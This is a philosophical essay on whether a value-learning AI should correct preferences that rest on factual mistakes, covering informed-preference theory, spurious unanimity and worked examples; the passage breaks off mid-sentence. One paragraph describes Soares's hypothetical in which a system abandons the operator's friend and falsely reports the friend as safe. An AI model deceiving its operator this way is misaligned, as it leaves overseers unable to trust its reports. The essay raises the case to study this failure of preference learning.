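# Whether a value learner should discount preferences that rest on false beliefs

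## The question and the distinctions it needs

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from evidence such as their choices, ratings or statements, and uses the result to choose actions. Some preferences rest on factual mistakes. For example, a patient may ask for a drug that does nothing for their disease, or voters may reject a building because they expect trouble that will not come. Others rest on plain dislike of other people, which no fact would change. A value learner must correct these preferences, give them less weight, or count them in full.

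*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, sets out the task of value learning for a machine far more capable than people. Soares argued that human goals are too complex to write down, so programmers would do better to build a system that learns them, much as they train a program to recognise cats instead of describing what a cat looks like. Researchers still call this the value learning problem, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that no proposal addresses the whole problem.

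Two methods recur in this literature. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of behaviour and searches for a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that would make the behaviour sensible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask or pay people, called raters, to compare or score a system's outputs. They then train a reward model to predict which output people would prefer, and train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The whole process, from the raters' instructions to the filtering and combining of their judgements, is a preference-learning pipeline. Kanwal and Tran (2026) observe in *Constructive Alignment* that both methods assume that a single objective can represent human preferences and that its authority does not change over time. Neither assumption obviously accommodates preferences that people would abandon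 if they learned the facts.

### Why a value learner needs a theory of mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes value learning as observing what the user says and does, inferring the user's preferences, and trying to make the world better by those preferences. He then considers the easiest version of the second step, in which the system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system can then predict the person perfectly, but Christiano thinks the problem of finding a reasonable account of what the person wants remains wide open. Perfect prediction only lets the system imitate the person, including mistakes such as a patient taking the wrong pill.

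To do better than the person, the system needs a model of which parts of the person's behaviour to discard as error. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". Predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, doesn't help in choosing one, because a system can predict a choice equally well whether it treats the choice as a mistake or as a matter of taste.

Many systems have assumed that people choose what they like best, apart from random noise. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) objected that human mistakes follow patterns. Noise averages out over many observations, but a false belief biases choices in the same direction each time, so a learner that treats these errors as noise grows more confident of the wrong answer. They proposed that the system infer beliefs, preferences and biases together. In one of their cases,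 a person walks a roundabout route through a small grid of restaurants where the noodle shop is closed. The walk is evidence that the person likes noodles if they probably believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

False beliefs can also come from the system itself. Soares imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. If it reports that the friend is safe either way, and the operator believes it, the operator may well prefer the outcome in which the friend was abandoned. Most people would reject that outcome if they could see it directly, but a learner that takes the operator's satisfaction at face value has no reason to reject it.

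### Separating beliefs from values

Decision theory supplies the standard way of taking a preference apart. Expected utility theory, in the summary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is an account of how to choose rationally when you are unsure what will follow from your acts, and its basic rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility:

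EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here *a* is an action and *s* is one of its possible outcomes. P(s | a) is how likely the person thinks *s* is if *a* is taken, and U(s) is how good or bad the person finds *s*. The action's expected utility is the sum of P(s | a) times U(s) over all the outcomes. The P terms represent the person's beliefs and the U terms represent the person's values, so a change in either can reverse a preference.

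The formula applies whether or not the beliefs are true and the values decent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that covers how attitudes cohere, but not which desires are appropriate or which beliefs are reasonable. The formula shows where a factual correction would go, but not whether anyone should make it.

The same behaviour can result from different combinations of beliefs and values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. A learner that already knows Ben hates anchovies has grounds to suspect a mistake, but it has been proved that choices alone are not enough to separate beliefs from values.

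### The refugee hostel

In an invented example of this distinction, a town asks its residents whether a refugee hostel should open there. The town without the hostel has a score of zero.

Resident A would gain 2 from the hostel, perhaps through extra trade, and would lose 10 if crime rose as a result. A believes that the chance of a rise in crime is 0.5. The hostel with more crime is therefore worth 2 − 10 = −8 to A, and the hostel without it is worth 2:

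EU = 0.5 × (−8) + 0.5 × 2 = −3

A opposes the hostel. But the true chance of a rise in crime is 0.02, and with that figure in place of A's own the sum is

EU = 0.02 × (−8) + 0.98 × 2 = 1.8

and A supports it. A's values are the same in both sums. The answer turns at a probability of 0.2, where gain and expected loss cancel, so a correction need not be complete to change A's mind, though a small one will not do. If A came down only as far as 0.3, the total would be −1 and A would still say no.

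Resident B stands to gain and lose the same amounts as A but knows the true chance that crime will rise. B also dislikes having refugees as neighbours, which lowers B's total by 4 whether or not crime rises. The total is therefore 1.8 − 4 = −2.2, so B opposes the hostel too. B has no false belief to correct, and even if B became certain that crime would not rise, the total would still be −2.

Both residents answer "no", so a system that has only their answers cannot tell them apart. Asking how strongly they object would not show why they object, because a third resident who has no dislike of refugees but puts the chance of more crime at 0.42 would also arrive at −2.2.

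Suppose that of 100 residents, 40 are like A and 20 are like B, so 60 say no, and the other 40 are in favour. The town's apparent preference then depends on how the learner treats the 60 who say no.

| Treatment of the answers | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Count every answer as given | 60 | 40 |
| Every A resident changes sides once corrected | 20 | 80 |
| A quarter of the A residents change sides | 50 | 50 |
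| Leave out the B residents and correct no one | 40 | 40 |

The middle two rows differ because they use different meanings of "correcting." A learner can calculate what A residents would want at the true probability, in which case all 40 of them change sides. Or the town can tell them the figure and ask again. Some may not believe it, some may lower their estimate too little to change their preference, and some may turn out to have had other reasons for it. If only ten change sides, the town is evenly split.

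"Leaving out" can also mean two things. The last row drops the B residents from the count altogether, but a learner could instead remove only their dislike and keep the rest of their preferences. With the 4 removed, B's total is 1.8, and the count, with no one else corrected, becomes 40 against and 60 in favour. The learner would then count B as supporting something that B opposes with full knowledge of the facts.

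### Actual, informed and mistaken preferences

The vocabulary for the A residents comes largely from the economist John Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. A person's *actual preferences* are those indicated by their choices and statements, mistakes included. Their *informed preferences* are those they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. An actual preference that disagrees with the informed one is a *mistaken preference*. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron wrongly thinks medicine B is, and asks for B. His actual preference is for B and his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi held that ethics and welfare economics should go by the informed preference. Philosophers use the term *idealisation* for the general practice of replacing what people want with what they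 would want under better conditions.

Informed preferences are, as Harsanyi says, theoretical constructs. Nobody can observe them as they can observe a purchase or a vote. They can also differ from actual preferences for reasons other than false belief. Harsanyi describes a habitual coffee drinker who has never compared coffee with most other morning drinks. This person may believe nothing false but might prefer something else after trying it. The hostel question concerns only false belief, so "mistaken preference" here means one that the person would drop or reverse if a false factual belief were corrected.

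B has a *bare antipathy*, a dislike of a person or group that would remain even if every factual error were corrected. The ordinary word "prejudice" is less precise because it covers hasty belief as well as hostile feeling, and some writers on value learning give it a technical meaning. The forum post *Goal completion noise errors bias prejudice preference and complexity* defines a prejudice as a preference that its owner would not agree with on noticing it. One of its examples is a pilot who, without realising it, accelerates harder when "Ride of the Valkyries" is playing. By that definition, a person who dislikes refugees, knows it and stands by it has a preference rather than a prejudice.

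A resident can have both A's false belief and B's dislike, for a total of 2 − 5 − 4 = −7. Correcting the belief to the true probability raises the total to −2.2. The resident's opposition is then more than two thirds weaker, but the resident is still opposed.

### Three separate decisions

The question of whether a value learner should "discount bad preferences" conflates at least three questions, and an answer to one does not commit anyone to an answer to the others.

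One question is whether to correct mistaken preferences at all. de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should help a person to smoke if that person values smoking only because of a false belief that it does little harm to health. The question also bears on public policy. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that people in rich countries typically underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated and overestimate extreme poverty, and that they base political preferences on such beliefs. They conclude that developers should hold AI systems to factual accuracy directly, instead of hoping that accuracy will emerge from what people approve. They grant that asking people what they would prefer if a belief proved false is better than taking approval at face value, but they doubt that the answers would be free of the influence of people's existing beliefs. Gabriel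 (2020), at Google DeepMind, also saw advantages in informed preferences in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, since using them would help a system avoid many errors that come from limited information and poor reasoning. The drawback, Gabriel noted, is that a system must apply "a corrective lens or filter" to its data to get from observed to informed preferences, and it then no longer relies on observation alone.

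Whether to count bare antipathy is a separate question that full information does not settle. Gabriel, following the philosopher David Hume, notes that a person can be well informed, reason well about means, and still aim at harming others. Correcting A can be justified by A's own aims, because A wants trade and safety and the hostel would serve both on balance, but leaving out B must be justified by something beyond B's aims, such as what the town owes to refugees. A learner might therefore correct A and count B (20 against, 80 in favour), leave out B and correct nobody (40 to 40), do both (none against, 80 in favour), or do neither.

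Somebody has to decide which beliefs are false and which preferences rest on them. In the example the true probability is 0.02 by stipulation, but in a real town the residents, the police and the hostel's backers might dispute that figure. It may also be unclear whether a particular "no" came from fear of crime or from dislike. The person or body deciding could be the developer who writes the raters' instructions, the raters, the residents themselves, an elected body or the system. Gabriel asks who has the right to make such decisions when people hold competing but reasonable beliefs about value, and argues for looking for a fair process instead of a single correct moral theory. Kanwal and Tran add that the way a system frames options and presents information can change what people believe and want, so whoever designs the question already has some influence over the answer.

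Either kind of misclassification would distort the result. If the learner classified all 60 opponents as A residents and corrected their preferences on paper, it would report unanimous support for the hostel, although 20 people oppose it knowing the facts. If it classified all 60 as B residents and left them out, it would find 40 in favour and nobody against, and would have discarded 40 people for a hostility they do not feel.

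## The case for setting aside preferences that rest on factual mistakes

### Hume on unreasonable passions

The case for correcting mistaken preferences starts from Hume's claim that a passion can be unreasonable only through a belief that accompanies it. He makes the claim in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), using "passion" broadly for desires as well as emotions. Hume argued that passions, unlike beliefs, do not represent anything. Being angry is a state a person is in, like being thirsty or tall, and such a state cannot be true or false, so only a belief can conflict with the facts.

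This can happen in two ways. A person may fear or hope for something that does not exist, or may misjudge cause and effect and choose a means that will not achieve the end. Even then, Hume adds, strictly speaking the judgment is unreasonable, not the passion. Without either error, reasoning can neither justify nor condemn what the person wants. In his best-known example, it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the ...".

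Hume's claim separates the two kinds of opponent in the hostel example. A is like the person in one of Hume's examples who wants a fruit because they expect it to taste excellent and stops wanting it once convinced that it does not. B has made neither of the errors Hume describes. Hume counted resentment as a basic human instinct, like benevolence and the love of life, and observed that an injured person may want the offender to suffer even if nobody gains from it. B's dislike could be just as basic, and any objection to it would have to be moral.

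Hume also thought that a passion gives way without resistance as soon as the person sees that the belief behind it is false. This psychological prediction is doubtful, since people can learn that a spider is harmless and still fear it. Hume does not explain why anyone else is entitled to act on the preference a person would have without the false belief, rather than the one they actually have.

### Harsanyi on informed preferences

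Harsanyi's answer begins from a principle he called preference autonomy: what is good or bad for a person ultimately depends on that person's own wants and preferences. This seems to leave nobody else a standard for objecting when Ron asks for medicine B, the wrong drug for his pneumonia. Harsanyi replied that Ron's other preferences supply the standard, because Ron wants to recover and his request conflicts with that.

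In 1977 Harsanyi called actual preferences *manifest* and informed preferences *true*. True preferences also had to come from a state of mind suited to rational choice. He excluded hostile preferences from the utilitarian sum on separate moral grounds, even when they were true. In his 1992 working paper he replaced "true" with "informed", a word he took from the philosopher James Griffin, because better information defines these preferences. He also required them to be genuine, which rules out a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands all day and tastes that people talk themselves into because they are fashionable.

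In the same paper, Harsanyi described what he called the *factual-assumptions model* of preferences that people reach by deliberating. He attributed the many preferences people form with little thought to innate and acquired drives. Someone choosing between two concerts makes assumptions about what each one offers. Some attributes, such as the quality of the music, make a concert worth attending for itself, while others, such as the chance to meet friends, make it useful for something else. How much an attribute matters depends on the person's attitudes, but whether the concert has it is a question of fact. The person must weigh the attributes, since each concert usually has something in its favour. The resulting preference is informed only if the assumptions are correct and cover all the important facts.

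This division limits what an outsider can correct. Harsanyi imagines Peter, a gifted young man who could become a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An observer could be right that Peter has misjudged his abilities, how long his interest will last, or his chances of finding a job. Those would be factual errors that Peter would want to know about. But an observer who says that mathematics is simply more valuable has not found an error, because Peter does not want to choose his career by that standard. Since correct information is the same for everyone, Harsanyi concludes that informed preferences can differ only where attitudes differ.

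Harsanyi presents all this as a modified version of Hume's view. He agrees that reason only discovers facts, and that a person's drives determine what they want once the facts are fixed. But he reads Hume as letting reason recommend only the means to ends that the passions have already set, whereas he thinks reason can also suggest ends, by showing which things have attributes that the person finds desirable in themselves. Their views are closer than this reading suggests, because Hume also allowed that a false belief can produce a desire for something as an end. In his example, someone who wants a fruit for its taste is wrong about the fruit itself, not about what it will lead to.

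In a note, Harsanyi admits that nobody has direct access to "correct information". An observer can work out only what another person would want if that person believed the observer's own best information, which may contain errors. Observers with different information will therefore attribute different informed preferences to the same person. The person, relying on their own information, will find that their informed preferences match their actual ones. Ron, for example, thinks his doctor is wrong about a drug, not that his own preference is mistaken. A value learner that corrects people in this way can be no more reliable than its facts, and the people it corrects will often think it is wrong.

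Harsanyi thought observers could still make good estimates. If an option has important advantages by a person's own standards and no significant drawbacks, the person would very probably choose it if they knew this. That is why a doctor can assume that a patient wants the most effective medicine. Harsanyi also thought that if most knowledgeable people get a great deal from something, observers could reasonably suppose that someone with no interest in it would value it too if better informed, unless something prevents that person from enjoying it. This second inference is much weaker, because an observer can mistake an unusual taste for ignorance.

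Knowing someone's informed preferences does not give anyone the right to enforce them. Harsanyi accepted coercion only where people would otherwise do themselves utterly intolerable damage or seriously harm innocent bystanders. He accepted refusals to help more readily, and wrote that he had no obligation to buy an alcoholic another drink, though he had no right to forcibly stop the alcoholic from drinking. A system that follows Harsanyi could therefore decline to act on a mistaken preference much more often than it could override one.

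Some writers accept Harsanyi's premise but not his remedy. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, agree that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them, but conclude that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences at all. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasoning leads beyond informed preference to happiness as the ultimate goal, though it allows that following people's preferences may usually be best in practice.

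### Brandt's test and Railton's adviser

Informed preferences are hypothetical, but in 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test that a person could at least partly carry out, which he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. The person vividly and repeatedly pictures what would probably follow from satisfying a desire and from leaving it unsatisfied. Brandt considered the desire rational if it survived this process. He wanted the reflection to be free of value judgements, so that only facts and logic could change the desire.

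Brandt's test can eliminate feelings that do not depend on any belief. Harsanyi describes a person who once had a bad teacher and, many years later, resents someone with a similar appearance or accent, perhaps without ever knowing why. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* explains that cognitive psychotherapy tries to undo such associations, and objects that it therefore separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones instead of rational from irrational ones. Harsanyi objected instead that a drug addict's craving might survive any amount of vivid reflection, and Brandt would then have to call it rational even if the addict, with full knowledge of the facts, had concluded that life would be better without the drug. Both objections matter to anyone who only wants to remove the effects of false beliefs.

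In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) turned the informed person into an adviser to the actual one. Lonnie, a traveller, feels unwell and wants a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated or that milk, which is hard to digest, will make him feel worse. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want in his present condition, and the answer is something like water. The switch to an adviser matters because information can change what a person needs. A fully informed Lonnie would have no reason to see a doctor, since he would already know the diagnosis, but he would want the uninformed Lonnie to see one.

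Harsanyi dealt with a similar problem by describing the options more precisely. Griffin had raised the case of a man who does not like caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. It would be odd to serve him caviar now because his better-informed self would enjoy it. Harsanyi replied that the man's informed preference is for caviar eaten with a trained palate, not with the palate he has now.

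### Serving the end without correcting the preference

Helping Ron and Lonnie may not require appealing to an idealised self. They are wrong only about means. Ron wants to recover and Lonnie wants to feel better, and a helper who knows the facts can serve those wants as they stand. The philosopher Donald Hubin describes a friend who wants only to make as much money as possible on the stock market and believes that Megamotors is a good investment. He writes that it would be perverse for an adviser who knows the stock will crash to recommend it because the friend believes in it. The adviser needs to know what the friend wants and which shares will rise, but does not need to imagine what a fully informed friend would prefer.

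Several philosophers have found this simpler picture attractive. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) mentions Lin as denying that an account of welfare needs idealisation, and *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* calls ideal desires the "deus ex machina" of the literature, brought in to answer any objection. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) defended a theory without them, on which a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they actually want. Only *basic* desires count, meaning desires for something for its own sake. Someone who turns on a CD player to hear a band benefits from hearing the band, not from the player being on. A basic desire adds its intensity to the person's welfare if satisfied and subtracts the same amount if not.

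In one of Heathwood's cases, a thirsty person wants to drink from a river without knowing that it is polluted. Suppose the desire to quench the thirst has an intensity of 4, and the illness would frustrate other desires with a total intensity of 15. Drinking then scores 4 − 15 = −11, and going thirsty scores −4. Going thirsty is better, and the calculation doesn't include any desires that the person would have only if fully informed. Heathwood concludes that quenching the thirst is good in itself but bad all things considered. To show that it is good in itself, he imagines both versions of the person's life ending a few minutes later, before the illness begins. The person then has a better time in the version where they drink.

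The A residents fit this theory well, because they are wrong only about how to get what they want. Heathwood and Harsanyi would both conclude, using the true chance of crime, that the hostel is good for these residents. The theory also fits Soares's operator, who believes that a friend is safe although the system has abandoned the friend. On Heathwood's theory, the operator's desire for the friend to be safe is satisfied only if the friend *is* safe, so a system cannot satisfy it with a false report.

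Errors about what something is like are harder to handle this way. Heathwood requires that a person still want a thing while they have it, so a disappointing fruit adds nothing to their welfare. That is correct in hindsight, but a value learner has to decide beforehand whether to fetch the fruit. It must predict whether the person will want the fruit after tasting it, which means predicting the desires of a slightly better-informed version of the person. People may also fail to want good things because they know too little about them, as when someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it but would love it. Heathwood can say that this person would be better off if they acquired the desire, as he says of someone who is content with Muzak but might get more intense and lasting satisfaction from Mozart. The learner must again predict what someone would want after an experience they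 have not had. Idealisation is therefore unnecessary when people are wrong only about means, as in much of medicine and public policy, but some form of it is needed when they are wrong about what they would enjoy.

Desires can also outlast the beliefs that produced them. Harsanyi describes an engineering student who studies mathematics as a tool and comes to find it interesting in itself. Similarly, a resident's fear of crime could turn into a settled dislike of refugees, and correcting the crime figures would then come too late to change it. Heathwood would not call the resulting desire a mistake. He even accepts that a terrorist who hates children and succeeds in making them suffer is well off, though he adds that a theory of welfare does not imply that this is a good state of affairs or that anyone should allow it. Under his theory, as under Hume's, the objection to bare antipathy has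 to be a moral one.

### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

A value learner that serves many people might hope to avoid judging their beliefs by acting only where they all agree. Economists call the underlying idea the *Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argued that the principle is much less convincing when people hold different beliefs. They imagined two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either of them could back down. Each gives winning a value of 1, no duel a value of 0, and losing, which is fatal, a value of −5. Each is 85 per cent confident that he will win, so each expects

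0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10

from the duel. That is better than 0, and both men want to fight. But they cannot both have an 85 per cent chance of winning. If the first man's chance is *p*, the duel is worth 6*p* − 5 to him and 1 − 6*p* to his opponent, and these always add up to −4.

| Chances used | First man | Second man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each man's own estimate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
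| Even chances | −2.00 | −2.00 | −4.00 |
| First man has an 85% chance | 0.10 | −4.10 | −4.00 |

The first man should fight only if his chance of winning is above five in six, and the second only if the first man's chance is below one in six. No single estimate satisfies both conditions, so even someone who knows nothing about how well the men shoot can tell that at least one of them is mistaken. Correcting Ron requires knowing which drug works, but here the conflict between the two beliefs is enough to reveal a mistake. Gilboa and colleagues also draw a more modest conclusion, that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, though they do not say it should not take place.

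Mongin (2015) named the phenomenon in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997. Unanimity is *spurious* when people agree on what they prefer but have conflicting reasons for it. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect an influx of foreign goods and people to end a way of life they consider backward. Others treasure that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and otherwise change nothing. Mongin argued that an observer needs a reason to favour the bridge, and that a preference alone does not provide one. The reasons must come from the people themselves, and theirs conflict, so their agreement counts neither for the bridge nor against it.

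This argument doesn't require anyone to be irrational, and such cases are not rare. Mongin showed that if two people's probabilities differ at all, and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree for opposite reasons. He had also proved that, under these conditions, a society that maximises expected utility can obey the Pareto principle only if it adopts some individual's probabilities or utilities as its own. It cannot obey a stronger version of the principle at all.

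Gilboa and colleagues avoided this result by restricting the principle. Their rule applies only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They proved that the rule holds exactly when society's utilities *u*₀ and probabilities *P*₀ combine those of its members *i* as follows:

u₀ = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ and P₀ = Σᵢ bᵢPᵢ, where Σᵢ bᵢ = 1

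The *a* and *b* terms are weights. With equal weights in the duel, society puts the first man's chance of winning at (0.85 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.5. The men's utilities add up to −4 whoever wins and to 0 if they do not fight, so society prefers that they not fight. The second equation is surprising because the rule covers only cases in which people agree about probabilities, yet it determines how society must combine their probabilities when they disagree.

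Averaging beliefs can go badly wrong, however, as Mongin had already shown with an example. Suppose 10 per cent of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each person how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them, that is, zero or two. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10 per cent, because the number is even only if the other person also drew one. If both give this answer, any weighted average is also 10 per cent. But someone who drew a black ball would have answered 90 per cent, so the observer can infer that both balls were white and that the number was certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the general point that the restricted rule can bind society to a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled their private information.

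Economists of the *ex post* school combine people's utilities with the observer's own probabilities instead of averaging people's beliefs. The calculation for the A residents is similar, since it uses their values and the true crime figure. Mongin objected that these economists do not say how the observer should arrive at those probabilities. His urn example suggests part of an answer, because what people believe is evidence about the facts even when a learner does not adopt their beliefs as they stand.

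Later work has changed the test for when agreement should count. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, reason that beliefs can be wrong but tastes cannot, so they respect a unanimous preference only if some single belief could justify it for each person if everyone held it. An exchange based on different tastes passes this test, but the duel fails it. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) deals with people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. It builds on a 2016 result by Danan and colleagues, who considered agreement among people with the same tastes and found that every probability society uses must then be a weighted average of probabilities individuals hold.

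Mongin went further and argued that unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is mistaken. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. Cynics welcome the destruction and would rather the poor stayed as they are, while sentimentalists want the convenience and regret the loss. Both groups think the bridge worthwhile on balance, but Mongin denies that their agreement settles whether to build it. Their agreement would count under the no-betting rule, because both groups hold the same correct beliefs and differ only in what they want.

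## Whether informed preference can serve as the standard

Harsanyi's standard depends on what a person would want if they had all the relevant information. That information might fit on a page for a choice between two medicines, but there is far more of it for a choice of career, faith or way of life. Several objections to the standard begin by taking the word "all" literally.

### Whether one mind could hold the information

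Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers have added conditions to the definition of something as good for a person if they would want it once they knew all about it. These require the person to know about the alternatives too, to be able to understand what they learn, to have experienced the options, and to reason well. Experience is required because facts about two films, for example, will not tell a person how each would affect them. Applied to a whole life, the definition refers to what a person would want after experiencing every life open to them.

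In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, the philosopher David Sobel (1994) called the approach unworkable because he thought nobody could meet this requirement. He argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another as it would otherwise have been. One of his examples is that someone who has had many kisses cannot find out what the next would be like for a person who had never kissed anyone. If the informed person lives the lives one after another, the order may therefore affect their judgment, and ten lives can be put in 3,628,800 orders. The order in which people learn ordinary facts may matter too. Someone who hears a crime victim's story before the crime figures could end up wanting something different from someone who hears the figures first.

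Sobel considered using amnesia to remove the effects of the order in which a person experiences different lives. The person would live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life is not much like living it, and the process might drive the person mad. A person's outlook also changes over time, so the informed versions of the same person at twenty and at sixty may give conflicting advice. Sobel suggested that an informed self might see its ordinary counterpart's life the way people see a future with severe brain damage, and conclude that the counterpart would be better off dead.

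Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, doubted that anyone could have an accurate forecast of every option. Connie Rosati made a related point in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) illustrated it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they would have no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin thought Rosati had shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

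These arguments are strongest against a definition of what is good for people, which has to give the right answer in every case, whereas a value learner can manage with a reasonable estimate. In a forum post, crazy88 and a co-author make this reply in defense of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They suggest simulating several versions of a person, which start from different times and develop along different paths, and letting them vote and trade as a parliament. No version has to live every life, so none needs amnesia, and the voting combines conflicting advice. But no member could compare their own life with all the others, and the result depends on which versions are included. If most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be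 mad.

Another reply is to require less information. *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post that sets out Sobel's argument step by step, says the argument's weak point is the premise that the judge of lives must never be wrong. The post quotes the philosopher Mark Murphy, who thought that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape both Sobel's and Rosati's objections. Norlin similarly suggests that Rosati might accept a standard based on everything a person is *capable* of knowing. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* also rejects the objection that it is not feasible to reconstruct informed preferences.

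The modest reply works well for narrow questions, since Ron can learn which medicine treats pneumonia without trying each one for a lifetime. It works badly for a system that claims to know whether someone would be better off as a soldier or a monk, because the choice would change the person who has to judge it.

### Whether there is anything to get right

David Enoch raised a different problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). It makes sense to maintain a watch because the time does not depend on the watch, and a well-kept watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and maintenance would be pointless. Harsanyi and other subjectivists hold that things are good for people because people want them. Enoch asks why, in that case, anyone should improve the conditions in which wants are formed. If better conditions make wants more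 accurate, there must be something for them to be accurate about, and subjectivists deny that there is.

Enoch did not think that informed preferences are justified as the standard just because they give more believable results than actual ones, since theorists could devise many theories with the same results. He was also not persuaded by the fact that people try to picture an option more fully before deciding whether it would be good for them. He thought they do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that value is independent of what they want. He conceded that subjectivists are in a better position if they openly aim to revise ordinary thinking about value instead of describing it.

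Fifteen years after attacking full information, Sobel defended idealisation against Enoch in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). He argued that there is something independent to get right, namely what the option would actually be like. Organisers of an ice-cream tasting might have people cleanse their palates between flavours, taste each one when equally hungry, and try the flavours in varying orders. These precautions ensure that people respond to the ice cream and not to a lingering taste of toothpaste, without assuming that there is a flavour people ought to like best. Similarly, a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Enoch maintained in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the difficulty remained.

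Sobel's answer seems sufficient for factual mistakes. The chance that a hostel will raise crime does not depend on what A wants, and A was objecting to a more dangerous hostel than the real one. Sobel's answer also limits how far idealisation should go, because it justifies adding only the information needed to picture the options accurately. Sobel notes that the philosopher Bernard Williams required people to be free of false beliefs, not to know everything, and that David Lewis required only an accurate imagination.

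Enoch's challenge also applies to the simpler approach of serving the ends people already have. Hubin gives authority only to what people want for its own sake, and Enoch asks what justifies ignoring their other desires. In the stock-market case the answer is easy, because the friend wants Megamotors shares only for the money.

### Change that is not correction

Learning can also change people who were not mistaken. Shemmer imagines someone whose fully informed self has gone through a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require. The convert wants the actual person to convert too, but Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the actual person to do so, even after hearing what the convert wants. Similarly, an uneducated labourer's informed self may have learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems, but this has little bearing on what makes a good life for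 the labourer.

Railton introduced his adviser to allow for such differences. Shemmer replies that the adviser still needs a standard for adapting the advice. If an adviser wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self, we would naturally conclude that he is spiteful, not that hard work is good for his actual self. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's good, which the theory was supposed to define. A learner could avoid this circularity by using a separate account of what is good for people, but then it would hardly need the adviser.

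Rosati's other objection was that people may not care about what their informed selves care about. Norlin's example is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self must empathise with the friends to grasp the discomfort this causes, but the woman may lack empathy and be unmoved by what her informed self wants. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them. That gives the informed self some authority over a blunt friend who would like to be kinder, though none over one who is content to be blunt. Sobel adds that people need not find a preference alien just because they lack it now. Someone who would love butter pecan ice cream after trying it already has a real connection with it.

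Unlike other changes, a correction removes a false belief that someone can name. Ron falsely believed that medicine B would cure him. Nobody can name a comparable error in the person who did not convert or the labourer who never studied mathematics. Real changes are often mixed. A resident who helps at a hostel for a year may learn that it causes no trouble and may also grow fond of the people who live there. Only learning that it causes no trouble corrects an error, even if the resident's vote changes because of the fondness.

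### Preferences that outlive their beliefs

Something a person valued only as a means can become an end, as mathematics did for Harsanyi's engineering student. Harsanyi called this *transmutation*, after the alchemists' imaginary conversion of iron into gold. People can do this on purpose. A lonely man may look for friends to enrich his own life, realise that this will work only if he truly cares about them, and set out to develop that concern. Harsanyi thought transmutation could also do harm when making money, seeking status or keeping fit took over people's lives and pushed aside activities with much greater value in themselves, contrary to their own informed preferences.

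Transmutation makes it harder to say whether a preference rests on a belief. Suppose a woman takes up running because she thinks there is an even chance that it will cure her asthma. A cure would be worth 6 to her and the effort costs her 2, so running is worth

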